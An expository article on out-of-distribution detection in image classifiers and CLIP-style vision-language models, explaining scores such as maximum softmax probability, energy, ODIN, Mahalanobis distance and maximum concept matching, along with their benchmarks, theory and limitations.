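# Out-of-distribution detection with CLIP and other vision-language models

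## From trained classifiers to lists of class names

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model should not try to classify. In image recognition, an input is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the classes the system has to distinguish. Anything else is OOD, and a detector should flag it before someone acts on a meaningless label. For example, a diagnostic system should pass a case to a doctor if the disease is not one of its classes. Early research on the problem focused on classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Since 2021, much of it has moved to vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and especially to OpenAI's CLIP, which compares images with text. This shift brought new methods and changed what "out of distribution" means.

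### Why a fixed set of classes forces a wrong answer

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for an image $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The system then returns the class with the largest $p_k$. The formula has no term for "none of these". If a dog-wolf-horse classifier is given a photograph of a brick wall, the three probabilities still sum to one, so it returns one of the animals. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, considered it intractable to fix this by also training on pictures of everything else, because there are endless other things to include and a network that could handle them might have to be enormous.

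One might still hope for a third each on the brick wall, which would give the game away. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explained why this rarely happens: the exponential grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the winning digit got 91% on average. Read as a statement of confidence, the number is worthless. They found, though, that OOD inputs tend to get somewhat lower winning probabilities than ID inputs do, and a detector needs only that difference. Their detection score is the maximum softmax probability,

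$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x),$$

and the detector accepts an image as ID when the score exceeds a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

Researchers throughout the field use two measures of success. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. It needs no threshold; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score did surprisingly well on AUROC. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it reached 95% against pictures of scenes. With the digit classifier, it reached 85%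 against printed letters, even though the classifier's highest class probability averaged 92% on those letters.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD images are in use. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It correctly flags 70 of the 100 OOD images, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution images, or 495, so about seven in eight flags are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem and reported a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of OOD images. Most later comparisons still rely on FPR95 and AUROC.

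### What softmax hides

The table below shows logits that the dog-wolf-horse classifier might produce for three photographs. The last column is the score derived in the next paragraphs.

| Photograph | Logits (dog, wolf, horse) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 12, 7, 5 | 0.992 | 12 | 12.01 |
| A brick wall | 6, 1, −1 | 0.992 | 6 | 6.01 |
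| A husky, hard to tell from a wolf | 12, 12, 5 | 0.500 | 12 | 12.69 |

For the dog, the exponentials are about 162,755, 1,097 and 148. For the wall, they are about 403, 2.7 and 0.4. The first makes up 99.2% of the total in both cases, because each of the wall's logits is exactly 6 lower than the dog's, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax. The husky is an ID image, but its probability is split between two similar classes, so its score falls far below the wall's.

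The husky's trouble was what led Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, to drop the softmax and use the largest logit itself:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

The change hardly matters on CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, where the AUROC was 90.22% against 90.08%. ImageNet-1k has a thousand classes, many of them similar, and there the maximum logit cut FPR95 from 68% to 56% against images of textures, but only from 66% to 63% against LSUN, a set of scenes. The paper claimed no mathematical novelty for the method, only that experiments on small datasets had hidden its value.

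Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits instead of the largest. They defined the energy of an image as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, a number that divides the logits, here usually 1. The detection score is $-E(x)$, so that higher means more likely ID. At $T=1$ it behaves as a smoothed maximum: never below the largest logit, and never more than $\log K$ above it. For the dog in the table, the logarithm of the summed exponentials is 12.01, and for the wall it is 6.01. A short identity connects the two families of score:

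$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - \big(-E(x)\big)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for ID images, and the softmax score subtracts one from the other, which removes the overall level and leaves only the margin between classes. The effect also occurs in real networks. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number with maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

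Averaged over six OOD sets, energy lowered the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%. The AUROC moved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and against textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. So the improvement is mostly near the single threshold used to compute FPR95. The theoretical case for energy is also incomplete. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that low energy corresponds to high probability density of the input, because training pushes the correct class's logit up. But the ordinary training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit of an image shifts the energy without changing the loss. Trained networks do give familiar images higher logits overall, but this is an empirical regularity that the loss doesn't guarantee.

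### Temperature, small perturbations and distances

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, came earlier than the maximum logit and energy, and it keeps the softmax but alters what goes into it. It first nudges every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the winning probability, and then computes the softmax at a high temperature:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\tilde{x})/T}}$$

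Here $S(x;T)$ is the maximum softmax probability of the original image at temperature $T$, for which the authors often used 1,000. At so high a value the exponentials are nearly straight lines, and expanding them gives

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\max_k f_k(x) - \bar{f}(x)}{T}\right)$$

with $\bar{f}$ the average logit. The ranking of images then follows the lead of the top logit over the average. At $T=1$ a lead of 10 and a lead of 20 both come out as practically 1, so the high temperature recovers a distinction that the softmax had squashed. It also removes a bias. For an ID image the losing logits tend to be spread out (a dog looks rather like a cat and nothing like a truck), and at low temperatures that spread pulls the score down.

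To first order, the pixel nudge raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found this sum to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same starting score, so the nudge raises the scores of ID images more.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to this return from probabilities to logits, and traces the maximum-logit scores back to it. Judging by the table above, the return is only partial. The highest logit for the dog and the highest logit for the brick wall each exceed that image's average logit by exactly 4, so no temperature can separate the two images.

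On one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% against crops from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. However, Liang and colleagues had tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images held out from each OOD set, which, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, yields a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD set in the benchmark. Users usually can't tune a detector this way because they don't know in advance what the OOD images will look like. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, which weakens this objection but doesn't fully remove it. ODIN helped much less in their hardest test, where they trained on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and used the other 20 as OOD. It still accepted 78% to 81% of the images from the unfamiliar classes, depending on the network,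 compared with 80% to 84% for the plain softmax score.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, left the outputs aside and measured distances among the network's internal features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of features just before the logits. From the training images they computed the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

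$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix rescales the distance so that a deviation counts for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. An image can be well on the dog side of the boundary between dogs and wolves and still be far from every dog in the training set. Softmax gives such an image high confidence because it is far from the boundary, but its distance score is poor because it is unlike the training dogs.

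The paper justifies its choice of Gaussian clusters by showing that if every class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. This doesn't prove that a softmax network's features form such clouds, and the paper claims only that they might. As evidence, it shows that assigning images to the class with the nearest mean classifies them about as well as the network's own output. With house numbers as OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, the distance alone had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than the 67.5% of maximum softmax probability but much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. It fell to 3.6% only after adding a small ODIN-like change to the pixels and combining distances from several layers.

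Work on scores of this kind continues, for example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), but these scores no longer give the best results. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared image-only detectors with detectors built on vision-language models. They found that the vision-language detectors performed better and attributed this to the models' semantic understanding.

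### How CLIP classifies from names

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in 2021, after training it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. It consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $I$ turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder $T$ turns a piece of text into a vector in the same space, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on their magnitudes.

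For each training batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, the two encoders produce $N$ image vectors and $N$ text vectors. This gives $N^2$ similarities, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question, with its own caption as the right answer and the other $N-1$ captions as wrong ones, and does the same for each caption with the images. Minimising the loss pulls matching vectors together and pushes the rest apart. Training uses no list of classes, and the shared space can come to represent whatever the captions mention.

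A user who wants a classifier then writes one. The ingredients are a label list, meaning the names of the classes $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and a prompt, the text that wraps each name, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder converts each prompt into a vector $t_k$, the image encoder converts the picture into $v$, and, in the notation of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*,

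$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ has the same role as $T$ above. The formula is the same softmax as before, with cosines as logits, and the text vectors replace a trained classifier's final layer. Because these vectors come from class names, adding a class requires only a new name and takes a fraction of a second, with no photographs or training. The procedure is called zero-shot classification because the classifier uses no images of its classes. Few-shot methods use a handful of images per class, usually between 1 and 16.

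CLIP uses the same formula, so it also lacks a "none of these" option. Suppose the cosines with "dog" and "wolf" are 0.27 and 0.22 for one picture, and 0.19 and 0.14 for another. CLIP's training settles on a $\tau$ of about 0.01, so the logits are 27 and 22 for the first picture and 19 and 14 for the second. CLIP labels both pictures "dog" with a probability of 0.993. The remedies for trained classifiers are harder to apply to CLIP. One can take the largest cosine, or an energy over the cosines, but cosines ignore vector length, so they lack some of the information about size that a trained classifier's logits contain. Mahalanobis distance needs images of every class to compute the means, and a zero-shot user has none. Maximum concept matching, the baseline for most later work, applies the maximum softmax probability to CLIP's cosines.

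### Two definitions of "out of distribution"

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Liang and colleagues formalized this with two distributions over images. The network learns from samples of $P$, test images come from a mixture of $P$ and another distribution $Q$, and the detector has to decide which of the two each image came from. Under this definition, what counts as OOD is fixed once training ends. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts more emphasis on classes and describes OOD samples as those outside the training category space. For an ordinary classifier the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because its classes are set along with its training data.

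With CLIP, an image can fall outside the user's list of classes even if the training data included many like it. A user whose list contains only dog breeds will want to reject a photograph of a piano, yet CLIP's training data probably contain thousands of captioned pictures of pianos, and the photograph is not hard to classify. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines CLIP-based detection as finding "samples that do not belong to any ID class text provided by the user". This definition does not depend on what CLIP was trained on or how well it generalises. If the user adds "piano" to the list, the same photograph becomes ID, even though the network's weights have not changed.

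Not everyone has adopted this usage. The 2025 analysis by Lee and colleagues is entirely about CLIP-style models, but it describes OOD inputs as those from a distribution other than the training data. In practice, its experiments follow the newer definition, since they build their ID prompts from class labels.

Much of the older task is unchanged. The system still compares a score with a threshold and names the class of any image it accepts, and the ID and OOD classes still must not overlap. A difficult image is also still distinct from an OOD one. An image that could show either a husky or a wolf is ID if both names are on the list, however low its score. Lu and colleagues assign such cases to selective classification, in which a model gives no answer when it has low confidence about an image of a known class.

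Under the newer definition, an OOD image need not be unfamiliar to the model. Under the older one, the model's output on an OOD input was unreliable because the model had never learned from anything like it. Now the detector may reject an image that CLIP could have named correctly, because its class is not on the user's list. Conversely, an ID image can be unfamiliar to the model. If "dog" is on the list, a thermal-camera picture of a dog is ID, even if CLIP's training data contained almost no such pictures. Researchers call a change in style, quality or setting covariate shift, and a change in what the picture shows semantic shift. Detection against a label list concerns only semantic shift. Some newer tests make this explicit by including corrupted or restyled ImageNet pictures among the ID images, which a good detector should accept. Miyai and colleagues describe this setting as full-spectrum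 detection.

Defining "out-of-distribution" by a list of class names instead of by the training data still seems justified. The training data of a web-scale model are too large and varied for anyone to say what lies outside them, and the developers of many later models do not disclose them at all. A user can at least read a list of labels. But passing a test under the newer definition shows only that a system can identify inputs outside the listed classes. It does not show that the system can detect inputs it cannot handle reliably, which was the ability the older literature considered important for safety.

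### The usual test

Most papers on CLIP-based detection report results on the same benchmark, which comes from work on trained classifiers. ImageNet-1k supplies the ID images, and its thousand class names serve as the label list. The OOD images come from four other collections: iNaturalist contains photographs of plant and animal species, SUN and Places contain scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns. According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark's versions of these sets were rigorously filtered so that no picture belongs to an ImageNet class. A detector scores all the images, and the ID scores set the threshold. Papers report FPR95 and AUROC for each OOD set, along with their averages over the four. Half of each average comes from SUN and Places, and so depends on telling objects from scenes.

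Studies disagree about how hard the test is. Miyai and colleagues regard all four sets as far from ImageNet in meaning, or far OOD, which may make the separation easy. Li and colleagues report that some studies count iNaturalist as near OOD, meaning that its classes resemble the ID classes, and Textures as far. A set that is far in meaning can still be hard for CLIP. When Lee and colleagues projected CLIP's image vectors onto a plane in their 2025 analysis, the Textures images clustered closely with those of ImageNet, and their detector also did badly on Textures. A flat projection distorts distances, so the clustering is only weak evidence of why the detector did badly.

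Harder versions of the test avoid some flaws of the four sets and draw both ID and OOD images from ImageNet itself. One uses ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, two small selections of ImageNet classes, and another divides the thousand classes into ID and OOD in several ways. Researchers in open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, had long tested their methods by dividing the classes of a single dataset, and Miyai and colleagues consider the two fields to have merged since CLIP.

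## Maximum concept matching: a score from class names alone

Maximum concept matching (MCM) is a detection score that needs only a pretrained CLIP model and the user's label list. It uses no photographs of the ID classes and no description of what OOD images might show. Earlier methods using CLIP also needed names for possible OOD classes. Fort and colleagues, whom Miyai and colleagues credit with proposing zero-shot OOD detection in 2021, added the names of likely OOD classes to the comparison, which required knowing them in advance. Esmaeilpour and colleagues then trained a text decoder to guess suitable names from each image. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) dropped the extra names and scored each image only by how it compares with the names on the user's list.

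### From class names to a decision

The method begins like CLIP's zero-shot classification. The user wraps each of the $K$ class names in a prompt, here "this is a photo of a ⟨name⟩", and CLIP encodes the prompts once, before any image arrives. For each test image $x$, the detector computes the cosine similarity $s_i(x)$ with every prompt, applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$, and takes the largest result as its score:

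$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the detector accepts the image as ID and returns the name with the highest similarity. Otherwise it flags the image as OOD.

Ming and colleagues made two changes to Hendrycks and Gimpel's score. They used cosines as logits and set the temperature $\tau$ to 1, a hundred times higher than the value of about 0.01 that CLIP uses for classification.

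The table shows what this does with a list of three names. The similarities are invented, but their size is realistic for CLIP.

| Photograph | Similarities | Raw maximum | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, one clear match | 0.25, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 1.00 |
| OOD | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.337 | 0.67 |
| ID, resembles two classes | 0.25, 0.25, 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.50 |

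The raw maximum ranks the OOD photograph above both ID photographs because it matches its best name slightly better than they match theirs. However, it matches the other two names almost as well. At temperature 1, the exponentials for the clear ID match are 1.284, 1.162 and 1.150, and the first makes up 35.7% of their sum. The OOD photograph's share is 33.7%, barely above the one-third it would get if all three names matched equally. The order is now correct, although the two scores are only 0.02 apart.

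### What the temperature changes

The high-temperature approximation given for ODIN in the previous section also holds for MCM. With $\bar{s}$ for the image's average similarity over all $K$ names, it reads

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1 + (\max_i s_i - \bar{s})/\tau}{K}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is $(1 + \text{maximum} - \text{mean})/K$. The clear ID match in the table has a mean of 0.18, which gives $1.07/3 = 0.357$. The OOD photograph has a mean of 0.25, which gives $1.01/3 = 0.337$. Both agree with the exact scores to three decimals. So the score measures how much the highest similarity exceeds the average, and it doesn't depend on how well the image matches the list overall.

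A trained classifier's logits can be tens of units apart, which is why ODIN needs a much higher temperature. CLIP's cosines almost always lie between 0.1 and 0.3, according to Ming and colleagues, so a temperature of 1 is already high. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) derived the same approximation and found that ranking images by maximum minus mean cosine changed MCM's FPR95 by less than 0.2 percentage points on its core benchmarks.

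This explains why the exact temperature hardly matters once it is high enough. Raising it from 1 to 10 shrinks every image's lead over the average by the same factor, so the ranking barely changes. Ming and colleagues found similar performance at temperatures from 0.5 to 100. However, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the right temperature as dependent on the dataset.

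At a low temperature such as 0.01, names that match the image much less well than the best one add almost nothing to the sum, so the score depends mainly on the gap between the best match and the next closest ones. This works for the clear match in the table. But the photograph that resembles two listed classes scores 0.50, well below the OOD photograph's 0.67, which is the same problem as with the husky in the previous section. At temperature 1, the two-class photograph scores 0.345 and stays above the OOD photograph.

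An audit by De la Jara and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. One of their label lists came from CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, many hard to tell apart. They tested the softmax score at CLIP's own scale, with and without a correction described below. The correction lowered the score's FPR95 on the birds by 74.7 points, so the uncorrected score must have accepted at least 74.7% of the OOD images, compared with about 23% for MCM.

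### Why softmax helps here and hurts a trained classifier

For trained classifiers, scores computed without the softmax tend to do better, because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. MCM discards that level too, but it usually beats the raw maximum. Ming and colleagues found this reversal even with the same image encoder, from CLIP-B, the smaller of the two CLIP models they mainly used. When they trained a linear classifier on its image vectors with ImageNet-1k labels, the average FPR95 was 59.89% for the softmax score and 35.92% for energy. When they used class names instead of a trained layer, it was 42.74% for the softmax score and 69.08% for the raw maximum.

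Their explanation starts from the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, pushes the correct logit up and the others down. The largest logit is then far above the rest before the softmax, which turns such large gaps into probabilities near 1 for ID and OOD images alike. CLIP's contrastive loss spreads the vectors widely over a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, where evenly spread points tend to be roughly the same distance from one another. An OOD image is therefore nearly equally similar to every name on the list. An ID image is slightly more similar to one name than to the others, but with a long list its highest similarity can be as low as an OOD image's.

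Ming and colleagues describe the softmax as magnifying this small difference, which seems slightly misleading at temperature 1. With a thousand classes, a lead of 0.1 over the average raises the score only from 0.0010 to about 0.0011. The softmax is useful because it subtracts the mean similarity. Some images have higher similarities than others to all the class names, whether or not any name fits, and the raw maximum mixes this general level with the evidence for a particular class.

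The general level of the similarities can also help separate ID from OOD images, though. With the CUB-200 list, De la Jara and colleagues found that the raw maximum had an FPR95 of about 2%, against 23% for MCM. This is probably because a photograph of any bird matches all 200 bird names fairly well, while a photograph of something else matches none of them well. The level alone then separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, but the maximum is only slightly above the average for birds because all the names are birds. Subtracting the mean therefore helps when the class names are varied but can hurt when they are similar.

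### The theorem and its numerical check

Ming and colleagues also offer a proof that the softmax reduces false positives. For an OOD image, let $s_{(1)}$ be the highest similarity and $s_{(2)}$ the second highest. They assume that some $\delta > 0$ exists such that, for every OOD image,

$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \big(s_{(2)} - s_i\big) < \delta$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the best-matching name. In words, once the best match is set aside, the remaining similarities are on average less than $\delta$ below the highest of them. This is their observation about near-equal similarities, written as a condition. Let $\lambda$ be the threshold for the softmax score and $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ the threshold for the raw maximum. According to the theorem, the softmax score accepts no larger a share of OOD images than the raw maximum does whenever the temperature exceeds

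$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)\big(\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_{(2)}\big)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

The proof shows that, under this condition, any OOD image that gets past the softmax score also gets past the raw maximum. Suppose the softmax score accepts an OOD image. Since $e^x$ is never less than $1 + x$, the image's best similarity must exceed the average of the others by more than

$$m = \frac{(K - 1/\lambda)\,\tau}{K-1}$$

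By the assumption, the average of the others is less than $\delta$ below $s_{(2)}$, so $s_{(1)} > s_{(2)} - \delta + m$. If the temperature is above $T$, the right-hand side exceeds $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$, and the raw maximum also accepts the image.

The assumption by itself rules out nothing, because cosines are bounded and a large enough $\delta$ always exists. The theorem is informative only if $\delta$ is small enough for $T$ to fall below the temperature in use. Ming and colleagues checked this with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist as OOD. From plots of the similarities and scores they estimated $\lambda_{\text{raw}} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$, $s_{(2)} \approx 0.23$ and $\lambda \approx 0.011$, which gives

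$$T \approx \frac{0.011 \times 99 \times 0.06}{1.1 - 1} \approx 0.65$$

They concluded that softmax at temperature 1 is provably better here.

The conclusion depends heavily on how they rounded $\lambda$. The denominator is only 0.1, and a small change in the threshold changes it a lot. A threshold of 0.0105 would also appear as 0.011 after rounding, and with it

$$T \approx \frac{0.0105 \times 99 \times 0.06}{1.05 - 1} \approx 1.25$$

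which is above the temperature they used. At 0.0115 the bound would be about 0.46. The condition holds only for thresholds above roughly 0.0106, and two significant figures can't show which side of that the real one was on. The formula also contains $s_{(2)}$, which differs from image to image, so $T$ isn't really a constant. For an OOD image whose second-highest similarity is 0.19 instead of 0.23, the bound is 1.09 even with the threshold at 0.011.

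A user can't get around this by raising the temperature, because the threshold changes with it. Let $g$ be the lead over the average that 95% of ID images reach. By the approximation above, the threshold at a high temperature is about $(1 + g/\tau)/K$. Putting this into the formula for $T$ turns the condition $\tau > T$ into, approximately,

$$g > \lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_{(2)}$$

The temperature cancels, leaving the condition that nearly all ID images have a highest similarity at least 0.06 above their average similarity. Some datasets don't meet this condition. It can't have held for Oxford-Pet, a set of cat and dog breeds, because the raw maximum had a lower false positive rate than MCM on that dataset in Ming and colleagues' experiments.

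None of this affects the measurements, which support the method better than the theorem does. In the setting of the numerical check, softmax at temperature 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with the raw maximum. Later work still builds on the theorem. *ΔEnergy* (2025) restates the theorem and its assumption, then claims a formal guarantee that its own score has a lower false positive rate than MCM.

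### Results on long and short lists

Ming and colleagues tested one unchanged model with different label lists. The OOD images always came from the four usual datasets, and the table shows CLIP-B's average results across them.

| Label list | Classes | MCM, FPR95 / AUROC | Raw maximum, FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 196 | 0.08% / 99.89% | 0.07% / 99.98% |
| Oxford-Pet | 37 | 1.70% / 99.62% | 0.14% / 99.95% |
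| Food-101 | 101 | 1.86% / 99.43% | 2.37% / 99.28% |
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 0.33% / 99.78% | 2.22% / 99.46% |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 2.60% / 99.32% | 13.93% / 97.71% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 42.74% / 90.77% | 69.08% / 83.59% |

The near-perfect results at the top come from easy tasks. Telling car models from landscapes, plants and surface patterns requires little more than recognising a car. Difficulty also depends on the variety of the class list as well as its length. MCM had an FPR95 of 7.09% with the 200 bird species of CUB-200 as the list, but 32.58% with 100 classes drawn at random from ImageNet. A list that covers many kinds of things is more likely to include a name that happens to fit an out-of-distribution image.

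The raw maximum performs about as well as MCM on the lists of cars, pets and food, each of which covers one kind of thing, but worse on the ImageNet lists, even the one with ten classes. The length of the list also seems to matter. When De la Jara and colleagues drew subsets of ImageNet classes and kept the OOD images fixed, the raw maximum fell further behind MCM as the list grew.

With the full ImageNet-1k list, MCM's FPR95 ranged from 30.91% on iNaturalist to 57.77% on Textures. The larger CLIP-L lowered the average from 42.74% to 38.17% and raised ID classification accuracy from 67.01% to 73.28%, but FPR95 on Textures rose slightly to 59.88%. These results were good for 2022. MOS, which fine-tunes a network on ImageNet, averaged 39.97%. However, energy on the linear classifier mentioned above did better than MCM.

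Ming and colleagues also tested MCM on two harder kinds of OOD image. The first test used ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, whose classes they had chosen to resemble those of ImageNet-10. For example, ImageNet-20 includes the timber wolf, which looks like ImageNet-10's Swiss mountain dog. MCM had an FPR95 of 5.00% with ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, and 12.91% with the two swapped. The second test used birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds as ID, and similar backgrounds without a bird as OOD. MCM had an FPR95 of 5.87%, compared with 39.57% for a softmax score on a fine-tuned classifier, which had probably learned to associate water with waterbirds.

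### Averaging several prompts

Writing several prompts per class can improve the score slightly without using any images. Ming and colleagues used five: "a photo of a ⟨name⟩", "a blurry photo of a ⟨name⟩", "a photo of many ⟨name⟩", "a photo of the large ⟨name⟩" and "a photo of the small ⟨name⟩". They averaged the five text vectors of each class into one and computed the score as before. With CLIP-L on ImageNet-1k, average FPR95 fell from 38.17% to 35.23%. Because the averaging happens before any image is scored, it adds no computation per image.

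The 80 prompts that OpenAI's researchers had written for classifying ImageNet did slightly worse at detection than these five. Lee and colleagues found that detection with vision-language models is highly sensitive to how the prompts are phrased, and averaging over prompts presumably reduces the effect of any single wording.

### The threshold needs ID images

Miyai and colleagues define zero-shot detection as using no ID images in training or inference. The MCM score meets this definition, since anyone with a label list can compute it. The full detector also needs a threshold $\lambda$ to accept or reject an image. Ming and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that a high fraction of ID images, for example 95%, score above it. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires a sample of ID images, so the full detector is not zero-shot under this definition.

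Published results don't reflect this requirement, because the benchmark supplies the ID images. The requirement isn't huge, since the images need no class labels as long as the user knows that each belongs to some class on the list. De la Jara and colleagues set their thresholds with 1,000 unlabelled ID images. With that many, the share of ID images that the detector actually accepts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 images, the threshold depends on the five or so lowest scores, and the standard error is about 2.2 points. The sample must also resemble the images that the system will meet in use, and someone who chose CLIP because they had no images may find such a sample hard to get.

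The user also can't reuse a threshold chosen for another list of names. At temperature 1, all scores sit just above $1/K$, so they shrink as the list grows. With 100 names, a threshold of 0.011 requires a lead of about 0.10 over the average name. With 110 names, the same threshold requires a lead of about 0.2, which hardly any image reaches, so the detector will reject nearly everything. Multiplying the score by $K$ corrects for the length of the list. But typical leads also depend on how similar the names are to one another, as the bird list shows, so the user still needs new ID images to set a threshold for a new list.

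Another possibility is to set the threshold from the images that arrive in use instead. *TTL* (2026), a detector that keeps learning while it runs, relies on the scores forming two peaks, one for ID and one for OOD images. It places the threshold where the scores within each group vary least. This removes the need for a separate ID sample, but it only works if the stream contains enough OOD images to form a peak. If there are hardly any, the same rule would probably split the ID images in two and reject the lower-scoring group.

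### MCM as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

MCM remains the baseline to beat for new methods, and researchers also use it as a component. *FA* (2025) learns its prompts from ID images and then applies an MCM-type score at temperature 1, or a variant that adds the similarities of image patches. The 2025 study of medical models uses MCM as the default score for all the methods it compares because it is simple and needs no retraining.

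MCM looks weaker on newer tests than it did in 2022. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* ran it with the ImageNet-1k list against three more difficult OOD sets: NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. MCM averaged an FPR95 of 78.83% and an AUROC of 77.15%, while the raw maximum averaged an FPR95 of 77.47% and an AUROC of 76.96%. The softmax's 26-point advantage on the four usual sets therefore disappeared when the OOD images were harder to tell from ImageNet.

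The same paper proposes LogitGap, which scores an image by the difference between its highest logit and the mean of the others. If that mean covers the whole list, the score is $K/(K-1)$ times the difference between the maximum and the mean of all the logits, so it ranks images in practically the same order as MCM at temperature 1. The paper proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's, but only for temperatures above $2(K-1)$, or nearly 2,000 for ImageNet-1k. The practical gain must come mostly from averaging only over the best-matching names, by default the top fifth of the list, which lowered FPR95 to 75.18%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that names unrelated to the image add noise to MCM's average.

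In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors across seventeen ID datasets and found that each exceeded an FPR95 of 80% on at least one. MCM had a lower FPR95 than the raw maximum on ImageNet-1k (60.0% vs. 72.7%), with OOD sets that differ from the usual four, but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (82.4% vs. 61.5%). With satellite images and line drawings as ID, MCM was close to chance, because CLIP doesn't match such pictures sharply with any name on the list, even the right one.

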